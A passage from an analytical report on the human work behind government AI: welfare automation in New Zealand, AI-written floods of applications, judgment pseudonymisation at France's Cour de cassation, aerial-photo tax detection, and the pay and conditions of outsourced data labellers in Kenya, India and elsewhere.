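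New Zealand has a law that makes automation easier. In *Government Cuts* (2026), the PSA complains that parliament rushed through a bill in late May allowing automated decisions on welfare benefits. The PSA also welcomes a report by the Maxim Institute, a conservative think tank, which recommends using AI to support human judgement, not replace it, in decisions that affect people's rights. In the PSA's *Poll* (2026), 53% of New Zealanders surveyed rejected the plan to replace some public servants with AI.

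The union, which was campaigning against the government at the time, also blames earlier job cuts at the welfare ministry for 14,450 people wrongly losing some or all of a benefit and 6,270 pensioners missing a winter energy payment (PSA, 2026). Short-staffed offices may well make more mistakes, but checking the union's claim would require knowing the ministry's error rate before the cuts.

On 11 November, four days after New Zealand's general election, managers proposed shrinking the agency that leads the government's digital work from 158 permanent posts, 24 of them vacant, to 113. NEWS WIRE's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026), which relies on union figures, reports that the agency would advise other departments instead of building services itself. Officials had warned ministers that careless back-office cuts could slow the adoption of technology.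 Such cuts could also weaken oversight, because a caseworker may notice a wrong decision but usually needs technical staff to find the cause. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a similar risk when it cut staff around the launch of its fraud software.

### Applications written by AI

The discussion so far assumes that agencies could keep enough reviewers if they wanted to, which may not remain true. People can now use AI to write applications, complaints and appeals at almost no cost, and AI agents may soon submit and follow them up too. If the number of requests keeps growing, full human review could become impossible however many officers a government is willing to employ.

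The best evidence so far is in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), which identifies 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in the number or complexity of requests to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. In nearly all 84 cases, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves.

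Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate and do not claim that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Their method could also miss cases because it depends on someone publicly blaming AI, and an application on a short online form looks much the same whether a person or AI filled it in.

The staffing arithmetic only partly supports the argument. If requests to the imaginary agency doubled, its 50 officers would have two and a quarter minutes for each, and it would need 333 officers to restore the full 15. That number is large but not impossible for an agency making two million decisions a year. VA processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in the 2025 financial year, according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. Spending the national average of 21.1 minutes on a final check of each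 claim would take about 700 full-time officials, roughly a quarter of the number of examiners VA has lost. This excludes the much longer work of assessing the claims, but it suggests that a proper final check is affordable when a decision may be worth thousands of dollars a year.

If demand grew tenfold, VA would need 7,000 officials for the final check alone, and the argument would be much stronger. Demand is unlikely to grow that much for benefits that each person can claim only once. It could grow that much for complaints, information requests and comments on planning proposals, because one person with an AI agent can send hundreds of them. Agencies may have to stop reading every one of these individually, but missing one usually does less harm than missing a benefit claim.

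The length of submissions is harder to deal with than their number. Nobody can read 4,000 pages in 15 minutes, so a court or agency will probably need AI to find the relevant passages, much as the VA's tools search veterans' files. Governments introduced some kind of AI tool in 21 of the 84 cases. An official can check a few cited pages quickly, but would need to search the rest of the file occasionally to learn what the software tends to miss.

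Fees, compulsory appointments and limits on applications are quicker to introduce, and governments used such measures in 14 cases. But they would deter many people with a good claim, especially those who are poor or find official procedures difficult. Some new applicants will always have been entitled to help but never managed the paperwork. Schmitz and colleagues prefer simpler, structured forms and digital identity checks, which let an agency limit how often each person can apply without charging them. Such changes can take years and need people who can redesign a service, work that New Zealand's digital agency would stop doing under the November proposal.

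## Annotation and correction work inside French public bodies

People at two French public bodies already do work that AI systems need. At the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, they train software to remove identifying details from judgments and then check the results. At the tax administration, they check whether software has correctly marked swimming pools and buildings in aerial photographs. New Zealand's government capped public service jobs before working out how much of this kind of work its new AI would need.

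### Publishing two million judgments a year

French courts used to publish only a selection of their judgments. In 2016 parliament decided that the public should be able to read nearly all of them online for free. It passed this change as an amendment, without an impact study, according to a working group whose report appears on Vie publique, a government information site. The change required a vast amount of editing, and parliament had no estimate of the work involved.

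The law requires the Cour de cassation to hide the names of the parties and other private individuals in each case. Judges, clerks and lawyers normally stay named. To protect someone's privacy or safety, the judge who decided the case can have other details removed, such as addresses or, in sensitive cases, dates of birth. Lawyers call this pseudonymisation, not anonymisation, because a neighbour who knows part of the story may still recognise the people in it.

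The Court built the software itself. AHJUCAF's *La numérisation et l'anonymisation des arrêts* (2025), a presentation of the Court's experience for an association of French-speaking supreme courts, describes how courts send in their decisions, a machine-learning model marks the details to hide, and people verify some of the results before publication. The reviewers reread the most important and most sensitive judgments, plus a small random sample of the others.

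Nearly 1.3 million judgments were online when the working group reported, and it expected publication to reach almost 2 million a year. If a clerk needed 15 minutes to edit each judgment by hand, two million would take 500,000 hours, or about 333 people working 1,500 hours a year. Rereading only one judgment in twenty, at ten minutes each, would take about 11 people. The Court could employ several times that number of annotators and reviewers and still need far fewer people than it would for manual editing.

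But without the software, France would probably have published far fewer judgments rather than hire the 333 clerks. German courts leave an estimated 99% of their decisions unpublished, and several German states are testing AI to reduce the work of removing names. The software made a new public service affordable, and that service then needed annotators and reviewers, which is broadly consistent with Gray and Suri's paradox.

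### What an annotator decides

*The algorithmic Arc of Work*, by the sociologist Girard-Chanudet, draws on fieldwork from 2020 to 2024 at the Court and the justice ministry. It traces how training data is produced, from the choice of categories to the labelling. Much of the conceptual work in building a model happens at this stage and is divided among legal experts, engineers and annotators, so it is easy to overlook once the model is running.

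In an invented judgment, a tenant named Sophie Moreau is suing her landlord. Her lawyer is also called Moreau, her brother runs a business called Garage Moreau, and the flat is in rue Moreau. The tenant's name must be removed, but the lawyer's normally stays. The Court recommends hiding the street and any company name that contains a person's name. An annotator has to mark each "Moreau" and give it the right category, because the software treats private individuals, legal professionals, companies and addresses differently.

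Some identifying details fit none of the software's categories, which cover names, addresses, dates and various kinds of number, but not occupations. If the judgment calls Sophie Moreau "the village's only midwife", anyone in the village will know who she is. The working group warns that a job, a family relationship or an unusual fact can identify someone as surely as a name. An annotator who notices the phrase can leave it in, stretch a category to cover it, or ask somebody to change the rules. Girard-Chanudet describes this kind of work as fitting an unstable reality into a rigid classification.

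These choices shape the model in the following way:

1. Annotators label the details in a set of judgments.
2. Engineers train the model on most of the set until it marks roughly what the annotators marked.
3. Engineers run the model on the judgments they held back and compare its marks with the annotators'.
4. Where the two differ, somebody decides whether the model or the annotator was wrong, and the team corrects the labels or trains the model again.

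If half the annotators label Garage Moreau as a person's name and half as an ordinary company, the model learns from contradictory examples and its test score falls. A mistake that all the annotators make is worse, because the test treats their labels as correct and can't reveal the error. Suppose the test judgments mention 30 businesses named after their owners, and every annotator has marked those names as safe to publish. A model that publishes all 30 gets a perfect score on them, even though the 30 owners can be identified.

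*Ground-truth is law* (Girard-Chanudet, 2025) uses the same French research to dispute the idea that machine learning eliminates formal concepts. Engineers call the labels they treat as correct "ground truth". At the Court, these labels amount to an interpretation of privacy law, applied one phrase at a time. The title is a slight exaggeration, since parliament and the judges decide most of what must be hidden, and anyone can challenge the result. But when nobody rereads a judgment, the annotators' usual practice effectively decides whether a phrase like "Garage Moreau" is hidden.

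The Court's software dates from 2019, according to ActuIA's *AI and Justice*, and models have changed a great deal since then. A current language model could probably apply a written instruction about garages named after their owners without thousands of labelled examples, which would reduce the hours of labelling. People would still have to write the instruction, notice cases like the midwife's, and label enough judgments to check whether the model applied the instruction correctly.

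### The annotators' standing

Most of the annotators are women, according to the abstract of a later article by Girard-Chanudet (Nouvelles Questions Féministes, *Résumés/Abstracts*, 2026). Girard-Chanudet describes annotation and the monitoring of algorithms as a silent form of care for the data, the software and the people the software will affect, and argues that this work goes unseen because annotators are isolated in the hierarchy and their skills are undervalued. Hiding the work, in this account, sustains the belief that algorithms are all-powerful.

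The Court's public account partly supports this. AHJUCAF's presentation discloses that people reread judgments, so the Court does not claim that the process is fully automatic. But it describes the software in some detail, including the list of categories, while mentioning the people only as an "internal team" and a verification step, with no headcount, hours or grades. The claim about belief in all-powerful algorithms is harder to accept, because one court's annotators are too few to explain a belief that people also hold in countries where these annotators are unknown.

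In the French civil service, pay depends largely on grade. An employer that classes annotation as clerical support will pay annotators accordingly, even when their work involves deciding how privacy law applies to the village midwife. Whether the Court's annotators are underpaid depends on how their grades compare with those of other court staff who exercise similar judgement.

Isolating annotators could also make the software worse. Annotators see the awkward cases first. If they rarely speak to the judges who recommend what to hide, a gap in the categories may last for years while each annotator handles it in her own way.

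### Why the work continued after launch

The Court began with its own judgments in 2021 and added civil cases from the appeal courts in 2022. Local courts followed from the end of 2023 and commercial courts in 2024, with criminal cases due by the end of 2026. Each court writes differently, so a model trained on contract appeals may do badly on a trial with witnesses, victims and children. Annotators probably have to label new examples whenever a new kind of court joins.

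The rules on what courts can hide in judgments may also change. Company representatives told the working group that judgments about failing businesses reveal too much to foreign competitors. Justice ministry officials suggested that a new law could allow courts to hide sale prices, financing terms or the number of employees a buyer takes on. Labelling a sale price would be harder than labelling a telephone number, because annotators would need some understanding of the deal to distinguish the price from an ordinary debt.

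Members of the public also create correction work. Anyone with an interest in a case can ask the Court to hide more information or restore something it has hidden. A senior judge decides, and the person can appeal to the Court's president. These judges are among the most highly qualified people in the French legal system, and any account of the software's cost should include their time.

Reviewers have to avoid hiding too little or too much. A name they miss may be impossible to withdraw, because companies download the judgments in bulk. Hiding too much makes judgments hard to follow, and legal publishers complained to the working group that without names they can no longer link successive rulings in the same dispute.

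Unlike the targeted rereading, the small random check lets the Court estimate how many ordinary judgments still show a name. If reviewers read 1,000 of these judgments chosen at random and find a missed name in ten of them, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. Across two million judgments, that would be roughly 10,000 to 37,000 with a name showing. The Court could then decide whether to improve the model or hire more readers.

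Private companies benefit from all this work for free. The working group cites a start-up, Jimini, whose AI tools rely partly on the published judgments and save lawyers 7 to 11 hours a week. Most of the judicial bodies it heard from wanted commercial users to contribute. European law lets a public body recover the marginal cost of removing personal data, but the group thought it would be difficult to work out what share of that cost was due to commercial users. It also reports that Spain uses the total cost of its system to calculate the average cost of accessing a judgment. France could therefore at least publish the total cost of its own system.

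### From aerial photograph to tax demand

Owners who don't declare a swimming pool or extension pay too little property tax. The tax administration (DGFiP) already looked for such omissions by cross-checking databases and using reports from local planning offices. In an answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the finance ministry presented the Foncier innovant project as a further way to protect local councils' revenue. The DGFiP tried it in several départements in 2021 and 2022. The slides *Using and harnessing artificial intelligence in the cadastre* (Guégan, 2024) show that the project covered all 96 départements of European France by 2024.

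For a swimming pool, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The national mapping institute supplies photographs taken from the air.
2. Software marks shapes that look like pools.
3. The DGFiP compares them with its records to find pools that nobody seems to have declared.
4. An official examines every possible anomaly.
5. The DGFiP asks the owner to declare the pool.
6. The DGFiP calculates the extra property tax.

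The fourth and fifth steps come from the DGFiP's own account. Robodebt had no equivalent of the fourth step. The owner also does some of the work. *Les Impôts préviennent les propriétaires gardois de piscine non-déclarée* (2023), a regional news report from Echo du Mardi, says people without internet access can get a paper form from the tax office.

Contractors built much of the AI in France's tax software. In a written question to the Assemblée nationale, a deputy said that the consultancy Capgemini was developing it, Google was storing the data, and a subcontractor in Madagascar was handling the mass processing. The software therefore depends partly on outsourced workers abroad, whose pay and conditions are separate from those of French officials.

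Relying on contractors makes it more important to track changes to the algorithm. DINUM, the government's digital directorate, reviewed the project and wrote that staff must be able to identify every change, however minor, so that they can reverse it in an emergency. The documents DINUM had received did not show that staff could do this. If a new version started marking trampolines as pools, officials would notice within days, but without a record of changes they couldn't tell the contractor which change had caused the problem.

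Buildings are harder to outline than pools because a photograph from above shows the roof, which may extend well beyond the walls, and a tree can hide half a garage. Surveyors used to sketch a new building and then add it to the cadastral map, the official plan of properties. Under Foncier innovant, software proposes the outline from the photograph and a person analyses it before it goes on the map. The deputy Marina Ferrari described this as "automated" map updating (Ferrari, in *Conséquences du projet « Foncier innovant » sur les missions des géomètres*). By October 2025, the DGFiP called it "semi-automated" in *Ajout des formes « vues du ciel » au plan cadastral* (2025), which lists data preparation, comparison with existing maps and human analysis as steps between the AI and the finished plan.

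### Two accounts of the same project

The French Sénat called the first results of the tax administration's AI eloquent and wanted the government to go further, while the deputy who asked about Capgemini found the trial unconvincing. Both could be describing the same software, because an error rate means different things at different stages.

In an invented example, the software marks 1,000 shapes as undeclared pools, and 300 of them are not. An official discards 270 of the 300 but misses the other 30, so 730 letters go out. The software's error rate is 30%, but only 4% of the letters go to people with nothing to declare. A union would naturally quote the 30%, since its members have to correct those mistakes, and the administration would quote the 4%. Neither percentage counts the undeclared pools that the software never marked. Readers of any real error rate from the project need to know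 whether it was measured before or after the official's check.

Unions' complaints are mostly about who will check the software's results. When the administration planned a trial on the island of Réunion, critics doubted that the software could cope with the steep terrain and said there were too few surveyors to verify its results, according to ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud*. One of these critics was Magalie Billard, an official of the union Solidaires Finances Publiques. The 2024 plan in Guégan's slides nevertheless includes all five overseas départements, including Réunion. Ferrari asked the minister what would become of the surveyors' profession. Slides published by La 27e Région (2024), a public innovation organisation, quote someone who describes the project as "a deep transformation of our missions and our trades".

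The union has a stronger complaint about a separate measure that doesn't involve aerial photographs. In November 2025 the finance ministry confirmed that it would automatically add missing "comfort elements" to the records of 7.4 million homes. Each element counts as extra floor area, which raises the tax. Solidaires Finances Publiques' *Taxe foncière* (2025) objects that this damages a system based on owners' own declarations. If the additions were wrong for only 1% of those homes, 74,000 households would have to get their records corrected. Under Foncier innovant, by contrast, an official looks at the evidence and the owner is then asked before the record is changed.

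Outside bodies have examined the finance ministry's AI fairly closely. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, covered the years 2018 to 2023 in *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024). An evaluation for the Assemblée nationale was positive about the tax project Foncier innovant but also raised questions about it. The administration advertises the human checking as a safeguard, so it is hardly a secret. The claim that AI systems depend on human labour therefore fits the tax project much better than the claim that this labour is concealed.

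### Counting all of the work

ActuIA reports that the administration expected Foncier innovant to bring in nearly €40 million in extra local taxes in 2023, based on results from nine départements. *Tax returns After swimming pools, soon verandas and garden sheds!*, a less authoritative source from notaires.fr, reports that the software had found almost 120,000 pools. If both figures refer to the same pools, the expected revenue is about €330 per pool.

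The labour needed for each correctly taxed property is:

Minutes per property = *c*/*p* + *d* · *k* + *F*/*N*

Here *c* is the minutes an official spends checking one marked shape, and *p* is the share of marked shapes that turn out to be real omissions. *d* is the number of complaints per taxed property, and *k* is the minutes each complaint takes. *F* is the total time spent on annotation and maintenance, in minutes, which the formula spreads over the *N* properties taxed. With invented but plausible values:

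| | Pools | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Checking (*c*/*p*) | 5 ÷ 0.7 = 7 minutes | 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120 minutes |
| Complaints (*d* · *k*) | 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes | 0.15 × 120 = 18 minutes |
| Annotation and maintenance (*F*/*N*) | 600,000 ÷ 120,000 = 5 minutes | 600,000 ÷ 20,000 = 30 minutes |
| Total with software | 15 minutes | 168 minutes |
| Finding and recording one by hand | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |

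In this example the software saves 45 minutes on each pool and wastes 48 on each building. Annotation makes little difference to the result for pools. For buildings, the result depends almost entirely on whether a surveyor has to visit and how often the software is wrong. A good result for pools is therefore weak evidence of how the project will do once it moves on to extensions and garages.

The project could also make money without saving any labour. At €40 an hour, also an assumed figure, officials could spend eight hours on each pool before the cost exceeded the first year's tax of €330, and the owner will owe the tax again the next year. But the money goes to local councils, while the DGFiP's staff do the checking. Extra revenue is a good reason to run the project, but it does little to justify cutting the number of officials, since it shows only that their work has become more valuable.

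The administration has put a figure on the project's cost, which ActuIA says includes investment, running expenses, training and staff recruited for the project. This is a better attempt than most, but the description doesn't clearly cover the time that existing local tax officers now spend examining photographs or answering owners. It also wouldn't cover the owners' time, which matters most for people who receive a letter about a pool they don't have.

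Counting the tax demands that officials later cancel is one way to measure the burden of complaints. Parliament has already done something similar for another property-tax tool, an online service for declaring who occupies a home. The Assemblée nationale's finance committee heard that the service's 2023 launch went badly wrong, and cancellations and reductions of tax bills remained very high in 2024. The same count for Foncier innovant, with pools and buildings listed separately, would show how many mistakes get past the officials.

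In its April 2025 report on AI, the Cour de cassation proposed checking whether a project's data would need annotation, and counting staff, computing and operation in the project's cost. For the Court's own pseudonymisation software, that would mean adding up the hours worked by the annotators, the reviewers and the judges who handle requests, and dividing the total by the number of judgments published.

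### From searching to checking

Even so, both projects may be worthwhile, because checking is often a better use of an official's time than searching. An official who spends five minutes on each marked shape checks 12 an hour and, at the accuracy assumed in the table, finds about eight undeclared pools. The software also scans every garden, so an owner's chance of being caught depends less on whether a planning office reported the pool. At the Court, people who might have spent the day deleting telephone numbers can concentrate on judgments where a mistake would endanger someone.

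This reply seems right for pools and for most judgments. But while a reviewer at the Court who rereads a whole judgment can find a name the software missed, a tax official who looks only at marked shapes will never see an unmarked pool. The DGFiP could fix this gap cheaply by having officials search a few hundred random plots by eye each year.

It is less certain whether staff benefit. Another article summarised in Nouvelles Questions Féministes, by Lison Burlat, compares two mostly female occupations in French academic publishing that faced much the same technology. Editors, who are better organised, intend to use generative AI to raise the standing of their work. Translators are more isolated, and publishers have reduced some of them to correcting machine translations or dropped them. Tax surveyors, who have unions and deputies to speak for them, are in a position more like the editors',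 while the Court's annotators, as Girard-Chanudet describes them, look more like the translators.

The gain also depends on the DGFiP keeping enough surveyors to check the outlines that software now draws. They could spend less time drawing ordinary garages and more time visiting properties where the photograph and the map disagree. If the DGFiP cut them, nobody would find out that a roof overhangs its walls by a metre, and the mistake would stay on the map until a later owner discovered it.

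## Outsourced data workers: what labour and platform studies found

The annotators at the Cour de cassation work for the court that publishes the judgments they label. Many public bodies instead buy their AI from a company, and the people who label its data may live on another continent. Flock Safety sells American police forces cameras that record the licence plate, colour, make and model of every passing car. Officers can search cameras nationwide to see where else a car has been. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* revealed that the company was using freelancers in the Philippines, found through the online marketplace Upwork, to label footage for its AI.

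Flock had accidentally exposed its training guides and an online panel that tracked the annotators' work. The guides told workers how to categorise images of people and vehicles. Wilkins reports in *AI Surveillance Startup Caught Using Sweatshop Workers to Monitor US Residents* that the tasks included sorting cars by colour, make and model, typing out licence plates and labelling audio clips of car crashes. Screenshots showed plates from New York, Florida, New Jersey, Michigan and California, so at least some of the images probably came from American roads, although it is unclear where all of the footage came from. None of this shows that an annotator misused what they saw.

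Flock apparently made no public comment. Van Pelt (2026), a critic of the company, writes in *Has Flock Been Hacked?* that Flock hid the material after reporters contacted it and had still not acknowledged the annotators in January 2026. That month, Flock said on its blog that its employees access customer data only in "tightly controlled, audited circumstances". But freelancers are not employees, and van Pelt points out that the company's current contract wording excludes raw footage from "customer data". The statement could therefore be accurate, yet a police force reading it would learn nothing about the annotators in the Philippines.

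### How little a city learns about the annotators

In March 2026 the city council of Berkeley, California, considered buying more from Flock and putting licence plate readers, fixed cameras, drones and private camera feeds under a single agreement with the company. The city's Police Accountability Board, a civilian oversight body, received the agreement less than 27 hours before the meeting at which it had to discuss it. In *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), the board objected to a clause that lets Flock keep using anonymised data for product development after the contract ends, and recommended nine changes. In *Public Safety Technology* (2026), Humbert, O'Keefe and two other council members proposed six changes, one of which would limit this use of the data to the length of the contract.

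None of these fifteen proposals addressed who labels the footage, where they work or what they earn, although 404 Media had published its findings more than three months earlier. Both groups were mostly trying to stop federal agencies from getting the city's data. This was a reasonable priority because outside agencies had already searched Berkeley's records using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of the immigration and border agencies. The groups focused on the risks they knew about, and the agreement gave them little reason to think of annotators.

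Another city body, the Berkeley Commission on Labor, did raise the subject in an April letter, *Public Safety Technology (Flock Safety contract)* (2026). It urged the council to pause its use of Flock because the company relied on "overseas sweatshop labor". Berkeley's 2009 rule against buying from sweatshops covers only clothing. The commission had little evidence about Flock in particular. It cited a news aggregator for the company's use of Filipino workers and general reports about the Philippines for their conditions, and did not say what Flock's annotators earn. In May the council voted 5–4 to extend the contract for 52 plate readers by one year for $200,000, and rejected the drones and extra cameras for the time being. Local News Matters reported a debate about solving crimes, privacy and federal access.

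In this kind of supply chain, the city deals with a vendor, and the vendor deals with a marketplace or an outsourcing firm, which pays the workers or hires another firm to do so. Fairwork, a research project at the University of Oxford and the WZB social science centre in Berlin that rates working conditions, has found that fragmented outsourcing can leave gaps in responsibility between clients, suppliers and subcontractors. Each buyer can know the price and quality of what it receives without knowing how many unpaid hours went into it. The workers know, but many have signed confidentiality agreements. A city that wanted this information would have to require its vendor to name every subcontractor and disclose how each one pays its workers. Berkeley's old clothing rule suggests that councils can think to ask for such information once a problem is well known.

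Sometimes the hidden workers do the task itself. *Data workers and AI*, from WageIndicator, a foundation that collects pay data, describes people in Madagascar who watch footage from supposedly smart cameras in Europe for the equivalent of about €100 a month. It describes them as "the algorithm", since they do the watching themselves rather than label data for later training. Flock's annotators, by contrast, helped to build software that can work without them, at least for a while. The buyer of the cameras was paying people to watch remotely and calling it automation. The French tax project also used workers in Madagascar, but it openly had officials check the results.

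### Hourly pay in India and Kenya

The most useful pay figures come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. *Development of AI* (Rani, Gobel and Dhir, 2024) combines a 2017 survey of workers on microtask platforms in many countries with 2022 surveys in India and Kenya. Microtask platforms split a job into small pieces, such as labelling one image, and pay for each piece. The 2022 surveys also covered outsourcing companies, which run offices and take on whole projects for clients.

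| Workers | Mean hourly pay | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, developing countries, 2017 | $2.10 | $1.20 |
| Platforms, India, 2022 | $3.70 | $1.70 |
| Outsourcing companies, India, 2022 | $2.20 | $2.00 |
| Platforms, Kenya, 2022 | $1.10 | $0.80 |
| Outsourcing companies, Kenya, 2022 | $1.10 | $1.10 |

Outsourcing companies had higher median pay than platforms in both countries, and the median is closer to what a typical worker gets. Rani and colleagues were surprised that the companies paid no better than platforms, where people compete for tasks with workers worldwide. This is true of mean pay, which a few high earners pull up on the platforms. Rani and Dhir, in *The Artificial Intelligence illusion*, also give median pay in developing countries as about $2 an hour, but this appears to be the mean.

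The figures are also several years old, and the ILO brief doesn't give sample sizes. Women on Indian platforms earned about twice as much as men, for instance, but without knowing how many women answered, it is hard to tell whether this is a real pattern or reflects a few well-paid people.

Most of these workers had more education than their tasks required. More than half of those in India, and 40% to 50% in Kenya, had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. One Indian annotator who labelled CT scans relied on the biology she had learned in class 10. Another joined an outsourcing company hoping to become a data scientist and realised three months later that labelling images for cars had nothing to do with data science. Rani and colleagues call this a risk of deskilling. Unlike the Polish endoscopists, who may have lost skill because a machine took over part of their work,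 the annotators had no job in which to use what they had learned.

The same combination of education and hardship appears in Latin America, where researchers gathered questionnaires and interviews from 911 data workers in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela between 2021 and 2023. A comparison of Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France found that platforms and subcontractors often recruit in lower-income countries where informal work was already common. A Venezuelan labeller living in Colombia told AFP that she worked for five platforms at once and earned 5 to 25 US cents per task.

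More recent figures from Kenya are only slightly more encouraging. *Life After Meta* (2026), by the WageIndicator foundation and the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, reports on 57 data workers. It found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover both their living costs and the costs of working for themselves, such as electricity and internet access. The respondents were volunteers who answered during a wave of layoffs, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

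### What Fairwork found at Sama

Sama is a data annotation company with more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda, and its clients have included Meta, Microsoft and NASA. Fairwork (2025) scored the company 3 out of 10 on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, down from 5 in its first assessment in 2023.

Fairwork had changed what it gave points for, so this result doesn't by itself show that conditions got worse. In 2023 it gave points for several promises, but two years later it counted only policies in force and promises that had changed something in practice. It could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 earlier commitments. Sama also refused to let Fairwork visit its offices or survey all staff, so Fairwork found its 32 interviewees through unions, other organisations and social media. People with a grievance were probably more likely to come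 forward. The interviews are good evidence that certain practices existed, but they can't show how many of the 3,300 workers experienced them.

Sama pays its workers on time and above the legal minimum. Its lowest monthly salary in Kenya is 30,805 shillings, or about $238. For a 45-hour week, that is roughly $1.22 an hour, close to the ILO's figure from 2022. Sama says this is part of its effort to pay a living wage, but Fairwork objects that the company's calculation leaves out food for workers' dependants.

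Some workers also told Fairwork that they met targets, corrected rejected tasks and attended compulsory meetings outside their paid hours. Sama then changed its overtime policy to count all of this as working time. On platforms, unpaid work is mainly looking for the next task. In 2023, 752 platform workers in 94 countries told Fairwork that they spent an average of 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities, such as searching for jobs and taking tests, according to the trade news site Outsource Accelerator. At that average, someone who gets $2 for each paid hour would earn $1.46 for each hour worked.

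Sama now matches its fixed-term contracts to the length of the client's project, so workers on long projects have longer contracts. But it offers no permanent contracts, even after several years. Between contracts it puts workers "on the bench", where they wait without wages or benefits for a possible renewal. Several workers said fear of the bench made them work longer and complain less.

Sama's new policy on freedom of association lets workers join a union and bargain collectively. In practice, workers said, anyone who brought up pay or hours was told they could quit. The company has since promised to keep complaints from affecting contract renewals, but it was too early for Fairwork to judge whether that worked.

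### Low scores are not inevitable

Fairwork (2025) also rated 16 online platforms, using company documents, evidence from managers and a survey of 776 workers in 100 countries. Upwork, where Flock found its annotators, scored 1 out of 10, for engaging with workers' organisations. Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known microtask platform, scored 0. Fairwork withholds a point when it lacks evidence that a platform meets a standard, which may simply be because the platform didn't supply any.

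Three platforms scored 8, including Egypt's Elharefa, which had scored 1 two years earlier and then made 14 changes to its terms of service. Terms of service are easier to change than working conditions, so the seven-point rise may overstate how much workers' lives improved. Still, some of the platforms' changes seem valuable, such as letting workers redo a rejected job or report clients who offer less than the local minimum wage. In its assessment of Humans in the Loop, a data annotation company with some subcontractors in conflict zones, Fairwork (2025) likewise argues that fairer data work is "a concrete possibility".

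### Distressing material and the difficulty of complaining

The evidence of psychological harm is strongest for content moderation, where people look at violent or sexual material all day to keep it off social media or out of a chatbot's answers. Labelling cars by colour is unlikely to cause the same harm, but workers can't always tell which kind of job they are taking. A founder of Kenya's labellers' association says in WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that he had to classify images showing nudity and even dead people. Flock's annotators also listened to car crashes.

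Long hours and insecurity also harm workers. Six in ten of the Kenyan workers in the 2026 survey called their work mentally exhausting, and the women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* says it is not uncommon for workers in Africa and parts of Asia to work up to 20 hours a day and handle 1,000 cases in a shift. Nobody could keep up that pace for long, so these figures are better read as describing what people do when tasks are available than an ordinary working day.

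Confidentiality agreements make this worse. Rani and colleagues found that workers, particularly in outsourcing companies, could not tell their families or friends what they had seen. An agreement meant to protect a client's product can therefore keep a worker from getting help and the public from finding out about the work.

Software also manages much of this labour. *Engineered precarities* (2026), published by GIZ, the German government's development agency, concludes that algorithmic management makes data workers and moderators more insecure. According to Rani and Dhir, platform workers run a high risk that an automated decision will reject their work without a clear reason or anyone to ask. Like welfare recipients under Robodebt, though on a smaller scale, these workers have already done what the system required and then have to prove it. Only eight of the 16 platforms Fairwork rated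 could show that they had a proper process for such decisions.

Some researchers have found ways around companies' silence. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers investigate their own workplaces. Miceli and Dinika's *Data Workers' Inquiry* describes the project as an attempt to restore workers' authority over knowledge about their own jobs. These workers know which questions to ask, and colleagues may tell them things they would not tell a university. But people who volunteer to investigate their employer are not a random sample. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), which used 81 questionnaires and a union's help, has a similar limitation.

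Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), five of whom belong to the African Content Moderators Union, audited the working conditions of moderators in Kenya and Nigeria using European data protection law, which gives people rights over the records organisations keep about them. An employer's own records are harder to dismiss than a worker's memory. Equidem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* draws on interviews with 113 workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines in 2024 and describes the harm as institutionalised. Despite differences in method and country, the studies all found low pay, insecurity and fear of complaining. Most are biased towards workers who were willing to talk, so they are stronger evidence that these problems are widespread than of what share of workers has them.

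### Why nobody knows how many data workers there are

In Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South*, broadcast in August 2026, the sociologist Antonio Casilli estimates that more than 160 million people do data work. Fairwork quotes a similar, older estimate of 163 million people doing any kind of paid online work in 2020, including translators, designers and web developers. The World Bank's estimate for online workers ranges from 154 million to 435 million. If Casilli's figure comes from estimates like these, it is much too high for people who label data for AI. It may be right under a broad definition of data work, but it would then count a different group from the people in the ILO's surveys.

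Even with an agreed definition, these workers would be hard to count. Platforms count registered accounts, so adding up their figures would count AFP's Venezuelan labeller five times. Appen, one of the larger companies, once advertised access to more than a million workers in about 170 countries, but it did not necessarily have work for all of them.

A headcount also gives little idea of how much work there is. Around 2007, Stanford researchers distributed 3.2 million images to about 49,000 people in 167 countries to build a training dataset. If each image had needed only one label, each person would have labelled an average of 65 images, which is perhaps an hour's work. Someone who did that hour of work counts the same in a headcount as someone who has labelled photographs in Nairobi for eight years.

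Official statistics don't help much in counting data workers. The Wire's *India's Data Workers* points out that India's labour force survey uses a list of occupations drawn up in 2015, where the closest match is "data entry clerks", so annotators may be counted with people who type up forms. Outsourcing companies could supply better figures, but their clients often want the outsourcing kept private.

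For a public agency, the global total matters less than the number of hours people worked on its own system. Flock had a panel that tracked what its annotators were working on, so it could probably give customers at least a rough estimate if they asked.

### How working conditions affect the data

Poor working conditions could also make AI less accurate, which gives a public buyer a reason to care even if it has no interest in labour rights abroad. In *The human cogs in the AI machine*, Rani and Williams argue that pressure to collect data quickly and cheaply affects its quality and introduces bias. They give no figures, and the size of the effect is unclear because companies have ways of catching mistakes.

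The usual safeguard is to have several people label the same item and take the majority's answer. If each of three people is right with probability *a* and they make mistakes independently, then:

Probability that the majority is right = *a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*)

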